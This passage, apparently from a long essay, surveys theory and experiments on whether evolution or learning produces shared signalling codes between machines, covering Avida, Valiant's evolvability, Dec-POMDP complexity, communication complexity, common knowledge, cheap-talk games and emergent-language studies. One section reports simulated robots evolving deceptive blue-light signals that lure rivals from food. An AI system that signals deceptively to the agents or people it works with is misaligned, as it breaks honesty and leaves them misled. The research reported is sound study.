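This is a reason to think that search may favour language-like structure, even if nobody asks for it. But the figure of 512 assumes that each lamp already signals one part, and something has to bring that about. Of the 40,320 perfect codes for eight states, only 48, about one in 840, give each lamp its own part. The others mix the parts up and work just as well for these eight states, so a search that rewards only complete success does not favour the 48.

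Rewarding partial success creates pressure toward a code in which each lamp has its own meaning. If there is a charging point in the correct wing, a lamp that reports the wing is useful before the other lamps mean anything, and a later change that spoiled it would lose the robots that charge. If the only charging point is behind the open door, there is no such pressure. So whether search produces a language-like code depends on whether the task rewards partial success.

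The figures in the table assume blind guessing, but real searches usually do better. If the robots get credit for each state they handle correctly, they can build up even a mixed code one state at a time, and agents have evolved working codes in many experiments. With only eight states, a compositional code is only slightly easier to learn, because it requires six colour meanings instead of eight separate signals.

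### Evolving logic from NAND

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) tested whether mutation and selection could build complex logic out of NAND. They used Avida, a platform for "digital organisms", which are short programs that copy themselves one instruction at a time and sometimes make errors.

Each population started with 3,600 copies of an ancestor with 50 instructions. Fifteen of these were needed for copying and the rest did nothing. Mutations could draw on 26 kinds of instruction, of which only one, nand, was a logic operation. An organism that correctly performed a logic function on 32-bit strings received extra energy, so it ran faster and left more descendants.

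Organisms could discover nine functions, and the reward doubled with each additional nand that a function needed. The simplest functions multiplied an organism's energy by 2, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU gives a 1 wherever two strings have the same bit, so it is XOR followed by NOT. Adding one gate to the four-gate XOR circuit therefore produces EQU with five gates, and an exhaustive search confirmed that five is the minimum. Each population ran for about 16,000 generations, counted at the ancestor's copying speed.

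| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 360 | 124 |
| Only EQU | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed even though they tested more genomes, an average of 21.5 million different ones compared with 12.2 million where every function was rewarded. There are about 5.6 × 10^70 possible genomes of the ancestor's length, so nearly doubling the number of trials didn't help without simpler functions to build on.

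No particular simpler function was essential, because each was missing from the immediate parent of the first EQU organism in at least one of the 23 successful populations. Sixteen mutations could have turned the ancestor into an organism that performs EQU, but the lineages took between 51 and 721 steps.

In one population that Lenski and colleagues traced, EQU appeared at step 111, and 18 of the steps had been harmful when they occurred. The harmful mutation immediately before EQU destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever carried that genome. When the researchers reversed the mutation in the first organism that performed EQU, it lost that function. A search that accepted only improvements would not have taken this route.

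The experiment is good evidence that selection can assemble logic that nobody wrote, without language. It isn't direct evidence about coordination, since each organism computed alone, with no partner whose rule had to match its own. The organisms also began with a working processor, a ready-made nand instruction and a well-graded series of rewards. Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" and answered that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate steps. That is a fair answer for a test of Darwin's theory, but machines that have to coordinate may face tasks where a partial solution earns no reward, as the populations rewarded only for EQU did.

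### Valiant's theory of evolvability

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant wanted to know which functions selection can reach in a realistic time. Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, treats evolution as a restricted kind of learning. An ideal function f gives the best response to each situation x, and the organism's current function r gives its actual response. Both take the values +1 and −1. The performance of r is

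Perf(r) = Σ f(x) r(x) D(x)

where the sum runs over all situations and D(x) is how often x occurs. A perfect match scores 1, and a function that is right only half the time scores 0.

In each generation, selection compares a limited number of variants of r on a limited sample of situations. It picks a variant that does clearly better than r or, if there is none, one that does about as well. A class of functions is evolvable if this process, from any starting point, very probably gets as close as required to any f in the class. The numbers of variants, samples and generations may grow only as a polynomial, such as n² or n³, in the number of inputs and the precision required. With n = 100 inputs, n² is 10,000, while the exponential 2^n is about 10^30.

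Selection receives nothing but the total score. It can't look at which situations went wrong and work out why.

This is enough for some functions. Valiant proved that monotone conjunctions are evolvable if all situations are equally common. A monotone conjunction gives "yes" when all of certain inputs are on, such as "start if the door is shut, the battery is full and the path is clear". Mutations add, remove or swap one input. Adding a required input raises the score, and once all the required inputs are present, removing an unnecessary one does too, so some small step always helps.

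Parity functions are not evolvable. Suppose a wall has 100 switches, some of which are connected to a lamp. The lamp is on when an odd number of the connected switches are up. A robot needs a rule that predicts from the positions of the switches whether the lamp is on, but it doesn't know which ones are connected.

Suppose its rule includes all the connected switches except one. The prediction is correct when the missing switch is down and wrong when it is up, so the robot is right half the time. A rule based on entirely the wrong switches is also right half the time. The score therefore stays at zero until the rule is exactly right, and the search cannot use it to tell whether it is getting closer to the right set among 2^100 possibilities. Valiant's formal proof relies on an earlier theorem by Michael Kearns, who showed that no efficient method can learn parity from overall statistics alone.

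The circuit needs at most 99 XOR gates, which can be built from 396 NAND gates, even if all 100 switches are connected. So a function can be easy to build and still be practically impossible for this kind of selection to find.

Other methods find it easily. A person would flip each switch once and watch the lamp. A learner that can only observe could treat each observation as an equation about which switches are connected, and solve the equations after slightly more than 100 observations. Valiant notes that parity is learnable in this ordinary sense. Machines that learn internally, as in Ellen's account, could therefore discover things that selection on total scores cannot. A machine that found the answer could send it to others as a list of 100 bits, which is a message but doesn't have to be in English.

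*Evolution is dumb and slow, right* answers the complaint that evolution is a poor algorithm by arguing that evolution is a physical process and isn't confined to code computed inside a machine. That can increase the number of variants tried at once, but there can still be too many to try. Ten billion machines, each testing a billion settings per second, would need about 4,000 years to try every setting of 100 switches and about four billion years for 120 switches.

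Fidalgo and Ye (2025), in *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm*, simulated Valiant's process with 5 to 50 inputs. Monotone conjunctions evolved in one or two generations at every size, and parity never evolved with more than five inputs. The way they measured success partly explains the speed for conjunctions, but not the result for parity. A conjunction of ten inputs is true in about one case in a thousand, so a rule that always answers "no" scores 0.998, and they counted any score above 0.95 as a success.

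Majority functions, which output "yes" when at least half of the inputs are on, evolved reliably with up to 30 inputs when the search could accept neutral changes. When it could accept only improvements, it succeeded in 60% of runs with ten inputs and in none with 20 or more. The door robots have the same problem on a small scale when they get stuck with one always showing red and the other always going left. Starting the search nearer to the target made it faster, but it still failed to evolve parity functions with more than five inputs.

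Valiant's limits apply to a single stage of evolution with a single target. Over several stages, simple functions can evolve first and become inputs for more complex ones. Evolution can build circuits of any complexity this way "as long as each layer is on its own beneficial". This fits what happened in Avida. Valiant also suggests that biological systems are modular because only small modules can evolve in one stage. If the same is true of signals, a code that evolves for a complicated task would probably consist of small parts that were each useful when they appeared, as in the example with three lamps. Having such parts would bring the code closer to being compositional, but not closer to English.

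The theory doesn't show that selection will fail on any particular task relevant to machines. Valiant acknowledges that parity functions may look biologically unnatural, and says the theory predicts this, since organisms could not have come to depend on functions that can't evolve. Valiant also leaves open whether biological evolution is more powerful than the model.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

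Evolvability depends on the problem, and so does the success of every other search method. In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that all search methods that never try the same candidate twice, including blind guessing, do equally well on average across all possible ways of scoring a finite set of candidates.

The sixteen pairings in the door game show why. Suppose each pairing could either work or fail, which gives 65,536 possible combinations of results. If a search tries three pairings and all of them fail, 8,192 combinations remain for the other thirteen. Whichever pairing the search tries next works in exactly 4,096 of those, so the earlier failures don't help it choose.

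The theorems allow one search method to be far better than another on every problem that anyone actually has, so evolution may still beat chance on real problems. Their average gives equal weight to every possible assignment of scores, and almost all of these have no pattern, like the typical functions in Shannon's argument. The real door game does have a pattern. If a pair of robots always fails, it will always succeed once the second robot reverses its rule, so a search that uses this can finish in very few steps.

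They do imply that a method beats guessing only when its assumptions suit the problem. Selection works well when small changes to a good design often produce a slightly better one, as with monotone conjunctions, and badly when they don't, as with the switches. A search in which an LLM proposes candidates relies on the problem resembling ones people have written about. That is often a better assumption for tasks people care about, but it may be of little use for finding a code between machines that has no human precedent. Neither method is better in general, so a claim that selection will find a way to coordinate has to be based on the task, including whether it rewards partial solutions.

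## What coordination requires in theory: information, not words

The second robot has two doors to choose from, so one bit from the first robot is enough. Most joint tasks last longer, and what an agent should do at one step depends on what it and its partners may see later. Computer scientists have a standard model for such tasks, which contains states, actions and observations but no words.

### A model of agents that see different things

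The model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, define it for m agents with these parts:

- S is the set of states the world can be in, and s₀ is the state it starts in.
- Aⁱ is the set of actions available to agent i.
- P(s′ | s, a¹, …, aᵐ) is the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the agents take actions a¹ to aᵐ.
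- R(s, a¹, …, aᵐ) is the reward the whole team receives for taking those actions in state s.
- Ωⁱ is the set of observations that agent i can make.
- O(o¹, …, oᵐ | a¹, …, aᵐ, s′) is the probability that the agents observe o¹ to oᵐ after taking those actions and reaching s′.
- T is the number of steps.

The process is "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and actions. It is "partially observable" because an agent's observations may not reveal the state, and "decentralised" because each agent acts on its own observations. A local policy δⁱ gives agent i an action for every sequence of observations it might have made so far:

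aₜⁱ = δⁱ(o₁ⁱ, …, oₜⁱ)

The aim is to find a set of local policies, one for each agent, that maximises the team's expected total reward over the T steps, E[Σ R(sₜ, aₜ¹, …, aₜᵐ)].

In the door game, the state consists of which door is open and the colour of the lamp. The first robot observes which door is open and sets the lamp's colour, then the second robot observes the colour and picks a door. In the model, setting the lamp is an ordinary action that changes a part of the state the second robot observes. Leaving wheel tracks or writing an English sentence can be modelled in the same way.

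### Why separate observations make planning hard

Bernstein and colleagues proved that deciding whether a team of two or more agents can earn an expected reward of at least K is NEXP-complete, as long as there are fewer steps than states. NEXP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and a NEXP-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. Some problems in NEXP provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so no such algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP either. Bernstein and colleagues published a fuller version of this work with Robert Givan in 2002.

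The proof turns a puzzle about tiles into a coordination task. The puzzle gives some types of tile and rules about which types may be neighbours, and the problem is to decide whether these tiles can fill an n × n grid without breaking the rules. In the coordination task, the environment shows each agent a randomly chosen square, and each agent names a tile without communicating. The team loses a point if the answers could not come from the same correct grid, for example if both agents saw the same square but named different tiles. Since neither agent knows which square its partner has seen, they can be sure of losing no points only if both have memorised the same correct tiling of the whole grid. Deciding whether they can do this is as hard as solving the puzzle.

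Without communication, each agent has to memorise more than a million tiles for a grid of 1,024 × 1,024 squares. The task becomes much easier if each agent can tell the other which square it has seen. Each sends a 20-bit binary number, with ten bits for the row and ten for the column, so they exchange 40 bits in total. They can then use a shared list to find two tiles that fit those squares, and neither needs a plan for the rest of the grid.

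### What free communication changes

Pynadath and Tambe (2002) proved a general result of this kind in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*. They extended the model with a set of possible messages for each agent and a penalty for sending them. If there is no penalty, and messages arrive immediately and without errors and can include an agent's entire observation, then no communication policy does better than sending everything. An agent that knows everything its partners have seen can work out what they would have told it under any other policy, and choose the same action it would have chosen under that policy.

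A team that shares everything is equivalent to a single agent that receives all the observations and chooses all the actions. The table shows how hard it is to find the best policies. Problems in P have polynomial-time algorithms, those in NP have solutions that a computer can check in polynomial time, and those in PSPACE need only a polynomial amount of memory.

| What the agents can observe | No messages, or messages that may have a cost | Free messages |
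|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees the whole state | P-complete | P-complete |
| Their combined observations reveal the whole state | NEXP-complete | P-complete |
| Their combined observations leave part of the state hidden | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| They observe nothing | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Free messages definitely make the problem easier in the second row, and very probably in the third, although nobody has proved that PSPACE is smaller than NEXP. They make no difference in the first and last rows, because no agent there has private information to share. Agents that observe nothing are easier to plan for than agents with separate observations, but they usually do worse.

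Pynadath and Tambe assume that team members have the same goal and the same model of the world, and that they all know how the others will interpret each message. Such a team already has the shared code that the door robots had to find. Even when sending messages carries no penalty, there may be so many states that a polynomial-time algorithm is impractical.

When messages have a cost, agents have to decide which ones are worth sending. Tambe's teamwork program STEAM has a simple rule for announcing that the team has reached its goal:

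τ × C_mt > C_c

Here τ is the probability that some agents will notice and others won't, C_mt is the cost of the resulting confusion, and C_c is the cost of the message. Suppose two robots are looking for a charging point and one finds it. If there is a 20% chance that its partner doesn't notice, and needless searching would use 30 units of energy, the expected loss is 6 units. A message that uses 2 units is worth sending, whether it is a beep or a sentence. Pynadath and Tambe found that STEAM tends to communicate more than it should in many kinds of task, because the rule is an approximation. Their exact test compares the team's expected rewards with and without the message, which takes far more computation.

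The hardness results concern the best possible policy in the worst case. Bernstein and colleagues built the tile task so that an agent's answer for one square has to fit with its partner's answer for any other square. Warehouse robots may only have to avoid the few robots near them, and a policy that is slightly worse than optimal may be good enough. The door game is also a Dec-POMDP, and anyone can solve it by checking sixteen pairings. The results therefore don't show that evolution or training will fail on an ordinary task. They don't favour language as a planning tool either, because engineers who discussed the tile task in English would still have to solve the puzzle.

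### How many bits have to pass

In *Some Complexity Questions Related to Distributive Computing*, Yao (1979) proposed a way to measure how much communication a task needs. Two people each hold a number the other doesn't know and want to work out something that depends on both. They take turns sending bits according to an agreed procedure. The communication complexity of the problem is the smallest number of bits with which some procedure always succeeds.

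Suppose two robots each store a map as a file of n bits and must check whether the maps are identical. The first can send its whole file and the second can reply with one bit, for a total of n + 1 bits. *Amortized communication complexity of an equality predicate* (2012) explains that no procedure that is always right can use fewer. There are 2ⁿ possible files, so with fewer than n bits, two different files, x and y, must produce the same exchange when both robots have x as when both have y. If the first robot has x and the second has y, each sends and receives those same bits, and the robots wrongly conclude that their maps are identical.

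The robots can check whether their files match by sending far fewer bits if they accept a small chance of error. The first robot treats its file as one large number, divides it by a randomly chosen prime, and sends the prime and the remainder. The second robot divides its own file by the same prime and compares remainders. Identical files always give the same remainder, and different files give the same remainder only if the prime divides the difference between them. That difference has at most n prime factors. For example, 1,000 and 1,030 differ by 30, so the primes 2, 3 and 5 fail to distinguish them, but dividing by 7 gives remainders of 6 and 1.

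If the robot chooses from a long enough list of primes, it will rarely pick one that fails. The number of bits it has to send grows only with the logarithm of n. For two one-gigabyte files, eight billion bits each, about 140 bits are enough to reduce the chance of error to one in a billion. If the robots already share a supply of random numbers, the number of bits needn't grow with the size of the files. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015), a set of lecture notes, credits this result to Yao.

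The answer depends on every bit of both files, but *Quantum Computing* (2019), another set of lecture notes, points out that the second party doesn't have to learn the first party's whole file. Similarly, an agent rarely needs to know everything its partner knows. It needs enough information to choose the right action, which for the door robots is one bit, however complicated the building is.

Communication complexity does not depend on grammar. If the robots need certainty, they must exchange at least n bits, whatever words they use. The sentence "Divided by 7, my file leaves 6." takes 248 bits at eight bits per character, whereas the two numbers take three bits each. But the six-bit message works only if the second robot already knows that the first three bits are the prime and the rest are the remainder. The English sentence explains part of this to anyone who knows English. Yao's measure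 leaves out the effort of agreeing on a procedure, which a language that both parties already know can reduce.

### Certainty over an unreliable channel

In 1978 the computer scientist Jim Gray described two divisions of an army camped on hills above an enemy in the valley. The divisions will win if they attack together, but either will lose if it attacks alone. Neither general will attack unless he is sure the other will too. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture him.

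Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, explain why the generals can never attack, even if every messenger gets through. Suppose General A proposes to attack at dawn and General B receives the message. A doesn't know that it arrived, so B sends a confirmation. Now B doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, and knows that A won't attack without it. A can confirm the confirmation, but whoever sends the last message never knows whether it arrived.

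No number of messages is enough. If some number were, there would be a smallest such number, and it would be at least one, because B cannot hear of the plan without a message. The sender of the last message would attack without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals only attack together, the other general would also have to attack whether or not it arrived. The last message would then be unnecessary, so a smaller number would be enough, which is a contradiction.

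What the generals lack is common knowledge. If φ is a fact, Eφ means that everyone in the group knows it, E²φ means that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The fact is common knowledge, written Cφ, if all of these hold:

Cφ = Eφ and E²φ and E³φ and …

Halpern and Moses proved that generals who are guaranteed to attack together must have common knowledge of the attack. They also proved that if messages can always get lost, exchanging them can't make anything common knowledge that wouldn't have become so anyway. Each delivered message adds at most one more level of one general knowing what the other knows. The proof doesn't depend on what the messages contain, so it applies whether the messenger carries a coloured token or a long letter. Strictly speaking, even people talking face to face can't make a new fact common knowledge, because they can't be certain exactly when each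 listener has understood.

But a finite number of levels is often enough, and reaching them can depend on whether a message is public or private. Suppose Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's forehead. Their father announces in front of both that at least one of them is muddy, which they already knew. He asks whether either can prove that they are muddy, and both say no. Alice now realises that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and said yes. She therefore knows that she is muddy, and Bob reasons in the same way. If their father had told each of them privately, neither could have worked this out, because neither would have known that the other had been told.

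Coordination without complete certainty is much easier. If the enemy captures half of all messengers at random, A can send ten and attack regardless, while B attacks if any of them arrives. A then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of attacking alone. Halpern and Moses also describe a weaker state, in which everyone learns a fact within a short interval of one another. This is enough for many practical tasks. For example, computers that hold copies of a database usually record a transaction at slightly different moments, so their records briefly disagree.

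Sometimes a shared clock helps agents coordinate more than further messages would. Suppose a message always arrives, either instantly or after one second. The sender has to wait a second to be sure that the receiver knows the message, and each further level of knowing what the other knows takes longer, so they never reach common knowledge. If they share a clock and the message includes the time it was sent, they have common knowledge of the message one second after that time.

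### Partners with different goals

So far, the members of each team have had the same interests. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a sender who knows something and a receiver who acts on the sender's signal, when the two want somewhat different outcomes. Suppose one robot needs a battery charge between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. A second robot decides how much to deliver and wants to match the need exactly, but the first always wants 0.1 more than it needs. Each robot's loss is the square of the difference between the amount delivered and the amount it wants.

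If the second robot believed exact figures, the first would add 0.1 to every request. The second would then do better to subtract 0.1, which would give the first a reason to add more. A code with two signals avoids this. The first robot signals "low" if it needs less than 0.3 and "high" if it needs more, and the second delivers 0.15 or 0.65, the midpoints of those ranges. A robot that needs exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both deliveries, so it has no preference between the signals. It prefers the low delivery if it needs less than 0.3 and the high one if it needs more, so it has no reason to mislead its partner.

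Crawford and Sobel proved that credible signals always take this form under standard assumptions. The sender divides the possible values into ranges and in effect reports only the range. In the battery example, if the first robot wants b more than it needs, the number of ranges N has to satisfy

2N(N − 1)b < 1

When b is 0.1, the robots can use at most two ranges. When b is 0.01, they can use up to seven, and when b is 0.25 or more, no signal conveys anything. The robots may still get stuck with a code that the second robot ignores, though before the first robot knows its need, both would prefer the code with the most ranges. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected some errors in the original proof that such codes exist, without changing the theorem.

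A larger vocabulary doesn't increase the number of ranges. The first robot could send "I need 0.42" in English, and the second would still have no reason to believe the exact figure. They can do better if they change what the first robot can do or gain. The second robot might read its partner's battery gauge directly, or the first might put down a deposit that it loses if a later check shows its report was false. Such commitments need a mechanism that both sides trust. People usually write the terms of a deposit in a human language, but a program could state them just as well.

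### Situations that nobody listed

The designer of a Dec-POMDP lists every state and observation in advance, and Yao's two parties know what they have to compute before they receive their numbers. So neither model directly covers a team that meets an unforeseen kind of situation, such as the window the first robot found when both doors were shut.

The best theoretical reason for agents to have a compositional code is that a receiver with only a table of signals can't interpret a new one. But the rule for combining signals doesn't have to come from human language. The binary numbers in the tile task use two symbols and a rule for place value, and they can identify squares that neither agent has seen. For a larger grid, the agents need more digits.

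Robots that can only send each other positions in binary can't communicate that the object at a position is a window, or that one robot has to lift the other through it. To coordinate on unforeseen tasks, agents therefore need a compositional code that they can extend, which could be either a programming language or English.

Agents also have to know that their partners have adopted each extension. Halpern and Moses give the example of a new communication convention that its inventors want to make common knowledge in a computer network. Following Clark and Marshall, they say people can get common knowledge by witnessing the same public event or by belonging to a community in which everyone knows certain things, as all licensed drivers know what a red light means. For machines, the equivalent of community membership is information that someone put into them before they joined the system. Designers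 can install any code this way, but LLMs from different companies already share English, so two of them can use it to define a new term the first time they interact.

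## Experiments in which agents evolve or learn their own signals

Since the early 1990s, researchers have tested directly whether search can find a shared code. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes the usual set-up. The agents must cooperate on a task that depends on information only other agents have, and they can send only a few discrete symbols. They learn from whether they succeed, and nobody tells them what a symbol should mean.

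### Codes that evolved

In *Evolution of Communication in Artificial Organisms* (1992), Gregory Werner and Michael Dyer simulated a population of animals that had to find mates. Only the females could see, and only the males could move. A female that saw a male nearby could make a sound, and the male's neural network turned the sound into a step or a turn. At first, the successful males ignored the sounds and walked in straight lines, which covered more ground than turning at random. Later, the females evolved calls that guided the males towards them, and the males evolved to follow the calls.

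In Werner and Dyer's simulation, a male that reached a female had offspring with her, so useful signals spread because their users reproduced, not because Werner and Dyer scored the animals. This makes the simulation closer than most later ones to the kind of selection Ellen describes, although Werner and Dyer still gave the females voices and the males hearing.

In *Talking Helps*, Jim and Giles (2000) used a genetic algorithm to evolve strategies for four predators that had to surround a prey on a 30 × 30 grid whose opposite edges were joined. The algorithm keeps the better strategies, recombines them and mutates the results. Each predator sensed the prey's rough distance and direction but couldn't see the other predators. At every step, each predator wrote a short string of bits on a message board that all four could read.

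A strategy was a table that listed a move and a message for every combination of sensor reading and board contents. There were 32 possible sensor readings, so the table grew very quickly with the length of the messages:

| Bits per message | Possible states of the board | Bits needed to write down a strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 64 |
| 1 | 16 | 1,536 |
| 2 | 256 | 32,768 |

The predators that could send messages caught the prey faster than the best ones that couldn't. One bit was enough against a prey that moved at random, but two bits worked better against a prey that moved in a straight line. Longer messages took more generations to evolve. Jim and Giles shortened the search by evolving one-bit predators first and then giving them a second bit. These predators did about as well as those that had two bits from the start, and used an average of 87 of the 256 board states, while the others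 used 252.

Jim and Giles also proved that the group behaves as a finite-state machine, a device with a fixed number of internal states whose next state and output depend on its current state and its inputs. The contents of the board are the state, the predators' sensor readings are the inputs, and their moves are the outputs. Each predator chooses its move and next message from its own readings and the board, so the board and all the predators' readings together determine what the group does next. A group without messages has only one state.

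The proof suggests that memory could also explain the improvement. The predators had no memory of their own, but a predator could read its own last message on the board, so the board gave it a memory as well as a way to inform the others. The comparison with silent predators doesn't separate the two benefits.

Three other features of the experiment made a shared code easier to find. All four predators ran the same strategy, so they could not develop different codes. Strategies that never caught the prey still earned some credit for staying close to it and blocking its path. The task also never changed, and Jim and Giles concluded that the predators could not reuse their code on a different problem. The researchers found it very hard to say what any symbol meant, because its use depended on everything else on the board.

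When predators have separate neural networks, their codes may not match. In *Evolution of a Communication Code in Cooperative Tasks*, Rawal, Rajagopalan and colleagues (2012) evolved two predators that took turns being blind. While one moved without seeing, the other stood still, watched, and sent it a number at each step. The pairs learned to catch the prey, but the two predators sent messages in different codes. The researchers then had one stationary predator guide two blind ones, and swapped the blind predators' networks once per episode. Each network now had to act on messages meant for either body, and both evolved to respond to them in the same way.

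In a third experiment, Rawal and colleagues compared predators that exchanged messages with predators that could see each other's positions. The messaging predators did slightly better against a fleeing prey, although an average over five runs is weak evidence for a small difference.

Mismatched codes also appeared in a larger population. Haley (2016), in *The Evolution of Language Groups among Cooperating Digital Predators*, evolved 64 predators that exchanged two-bit messages in random pairs. In one task they had to find out whether they were compatible mates, and in the other they had to reach a prey from opposite sides at the same moment. Haley grouped the predators by the messages they sent and, separately, by the partners they succeeded with, and the two groupings matched poorly. Many predators sent one code and responded to another. Two such predators can still cooperate if each understands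 what the other sends.

### Evolution can also produce misleading signals

All these predators shared the benefit of success. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Dario Floreano and colleagues (2007) varied how far the agents' interests coincided. Their simulated robots had to find food and avoid poison. The food and poison both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only from close by. The robots could also produce blue light, which had no meaning at the start.

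The researchers evolved 100 groups of ten robots for 500 generations. The robots in a group were either closely related or unrelated, and the researchers selected either the best individuals or the best groups. Useful signals evolved if the robots were related or if selection acted on groups. When the robots were unrelated and competed as individuals, they evolved to shine their blue lights when they were away from the food, which lured rivals away from it. These robots did worse than robots with disabled lights.

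This agrees with Crawford and Sobel's theory that reliable signals depend on common interests. It also weakens the argument from selection, because selection acted on every group but produced useful communication only under some conditions. Even the cooperative groups did not always find the best code. Some evolved to signal near food and others near poison, which worked less well. The groups that signaled near poison seldom changed, because a change in the signal would have required a matching change in the response.

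In the University of Alberta thesis *Evolving Recurrent Neural Networks for Emergent Communication*, Sirota (2019) tested evolution on the kind of network that other researchers were training with gradients. A speaker network received a concept such as "dog" and sent a few symbols to a listener network, which had to pick the dog from a set that might also include a wolf, a duck and a mosquito. A genetic algorithm evolved the connection strengths of both networks and, in some runs, their wiring too. The evolved pairs did much better than chance but worse than earlier pairs trained with gradients. Networks with evolved wiring could beat those with a simple fixed design, but none beat a standard human-designed network.

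### Codes that agents learned

From 2016, most researchers used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and adjusts its network to favour those that lead to reward. In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jakob Foerster and colleagues compared two ways of learning to signal. In one, agents learned only from reward. In the other, corrections based on the receiver's errors passed back through the channel to the sender during training, but afterwards the agents could send only single bits.

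Both methods solved a riddle about three prisoners who could communicate only through a light switch. In a harder task, each of two agents saw a handwritten digit and had to identify the other's after exchanging a few bits. The agents that learned only from reward failed, while those that passed corrections developed a binary code for the ten digits. During training, however, the successful agents were joined as parts of one larger network, in the way Lazaridou and Baroni describe, so their success is weaker evidence about agents that meet as separate systems.

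In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2017), Angeliki Lazaridou, Alexander Peysakhovich and Marco Baroni showed two agents the same pair of photographs. The sender knew which photograph was the target and sent one symbol to the receiver, which had to pick the target. The pairs succeeded almost every time, compared with half the time by chance. But in 2018 Diane Bouchacourt and Baroni found that agents trained in such a game also succeeded when shown random noise instead of photographs. The symbols seemed to describe low-level features of the images rather than the objects in them, so the success rate alone was not evidence that the agents had invented words for objects.

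In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (2018), Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel put agents in a simulated space with coloured landmarks. An agent might have the private goal of getting another agent to the red landmark. The agents developed separate symbols for actions, landmarks and agents, and combined them. When Mordatch and Abbeel disallowed messages, some agents pointed by turning their gaze to the landmark, some led their partner there, and some pushed a partner that could not see. The designers had provided bodies and gaze for other purposes, so search can find a channel that nobody intended for communication.

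These agents had two unusual advantages. They all shared one neural network, and gradients could pass through their simulated world, as Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Grunts to Grammar*. A robot in a real building can't calculate how a small change in its signal would alter everything that follows.

### When a code becomes compositional

Agents that are free to use any code often develop one that isn't compositional. Satwik Kottur and colleagues showed this in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017), using a question-and-answer game. One agent saw one of 64 objects, which varied in shape, colour and style, with four possible values for each. The other agent had to find out two of these attributes by exchanging symbols with the first over two rounds. The researchers held some objects back from training and tested the agents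 on them.

| Symbols for questions | Symbols for answers | Does the answerer remember earlier rounds? | Success on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | yes | 26% |
| 3 | 12 | yes | 38% |
| 3 | 4 | no | 74% |

With 64 symbols, the answering agent could give each object its own symbol, which worked perfectly in training but failed on new objects. With twelve, it had one symbol for each attribute value, but it could still combine symbols across rounds in arbitrary ways. When the researchers gave it only four symbols and no memory, it had to use the current question to decide what to report, and its symbols took on consistent meanings.

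This fits the earlier count of lamp codes, in which very few of the perfect codes gave each lamp its own part of the message. Agents are therefore unlikely to settle on one of those codes unless the reward or something else favours them. Mordatch and Abbeel similarly rewarded their agents for reusing common symbols, which kept the vocabulary small.

Agents can sometimes describe new combinations using a code that isn't measurably compositional. In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues (2020) found that agents trained on a large enough variety of inputs could do this, and that their success was unrelated to how compositional their codes were. But new learners picked up the more compositional codes more easily, so compositional structure may matter more for passing a code on than for describing something new.

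### Sending a rule instead of a label

In most of these games, a listener chooses from a list. *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (Capone, 2026) set a harder problem, in which one network had to signal to another how to do something. The idea comes from a study of two people with severe aphasia, a loss of language. They worked out hidden rules from examples as well as healthy people did, and conveyed them by gesture or drawing.

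In Capone's version, a speaker network sees a few examples of a coloured grid before and after a transformation, such as a rotation or a change of colours. It then sends eight symbols from an alphabet of 32 to a second network, which has not seen the examples and has to apply the same transformation to a new grid. The networks trained on single operations, pairs and triples. Capone then tested them on three-step transformations that matched no transformation in training, even in a rotated or recoloured form. Capone had held back 300 triples, but this requirement ruled out 200 of them.

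| What the speaker learned from | Exact success on new triples |
|---|---|
| Reward only | 15.8% |
| Corrections passed back through the symbols | 19.1% |
| Corrections passed back, with lists of real numbers in place of symbols | 19.2% |

Eight invented symbols therefore carried almost as much useful information as an unrestricted list of numbers. The second network also depended on the messages it received. When Capone gave it a message from a different episode, it almost never got a whole grid right. A new network that had played no part in inventing the code could learn it, and solved 11 to 12% of the new triples using the reward-trained code. When Capone shuffled the messages between episodes, a new network solved only 0.4%.

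The code showed little of the compositional structure expected of language. A message for a pair of operations contained the usual message for one of those operations in only 2 to 4% of cases, compared with about 1% by chance. This counts against the premise that agents need a compositional code to communicate something new. The evidence is limited, though, because the networks failed on more than 80% of new triples, and every triple was a sequence of operations they had practised.

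Reward alone often left the networks stuck. When Capone presented all the operations together from the start, the speaker drifted towards sending the same message whatever it saw. The listener learned to ignore the message, and the speaker then gained nothing by varying it. Success on new triples fell to 2.3%. Capone prevented this by teaching single operations first, or by rewarding the speaker for messages that depended on what it saw. The problem never arose in another set of rules, and Capone could not find a feature that predicted when it would.

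### Agents that cannot understand themselves

The foraging games of Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues are a stricter test of learning from reward, because the agents shared no parameters and no gradients passed between them. Two agents moved on a 5 × 5 grid that held two items with different scores. Each agent saw only the squares next to it, could learn the score of only one item, and couldn't see its partner. At each step, it could send one of four symbols. The agents succeeded if both picked up the higher-scoring item at the same time.

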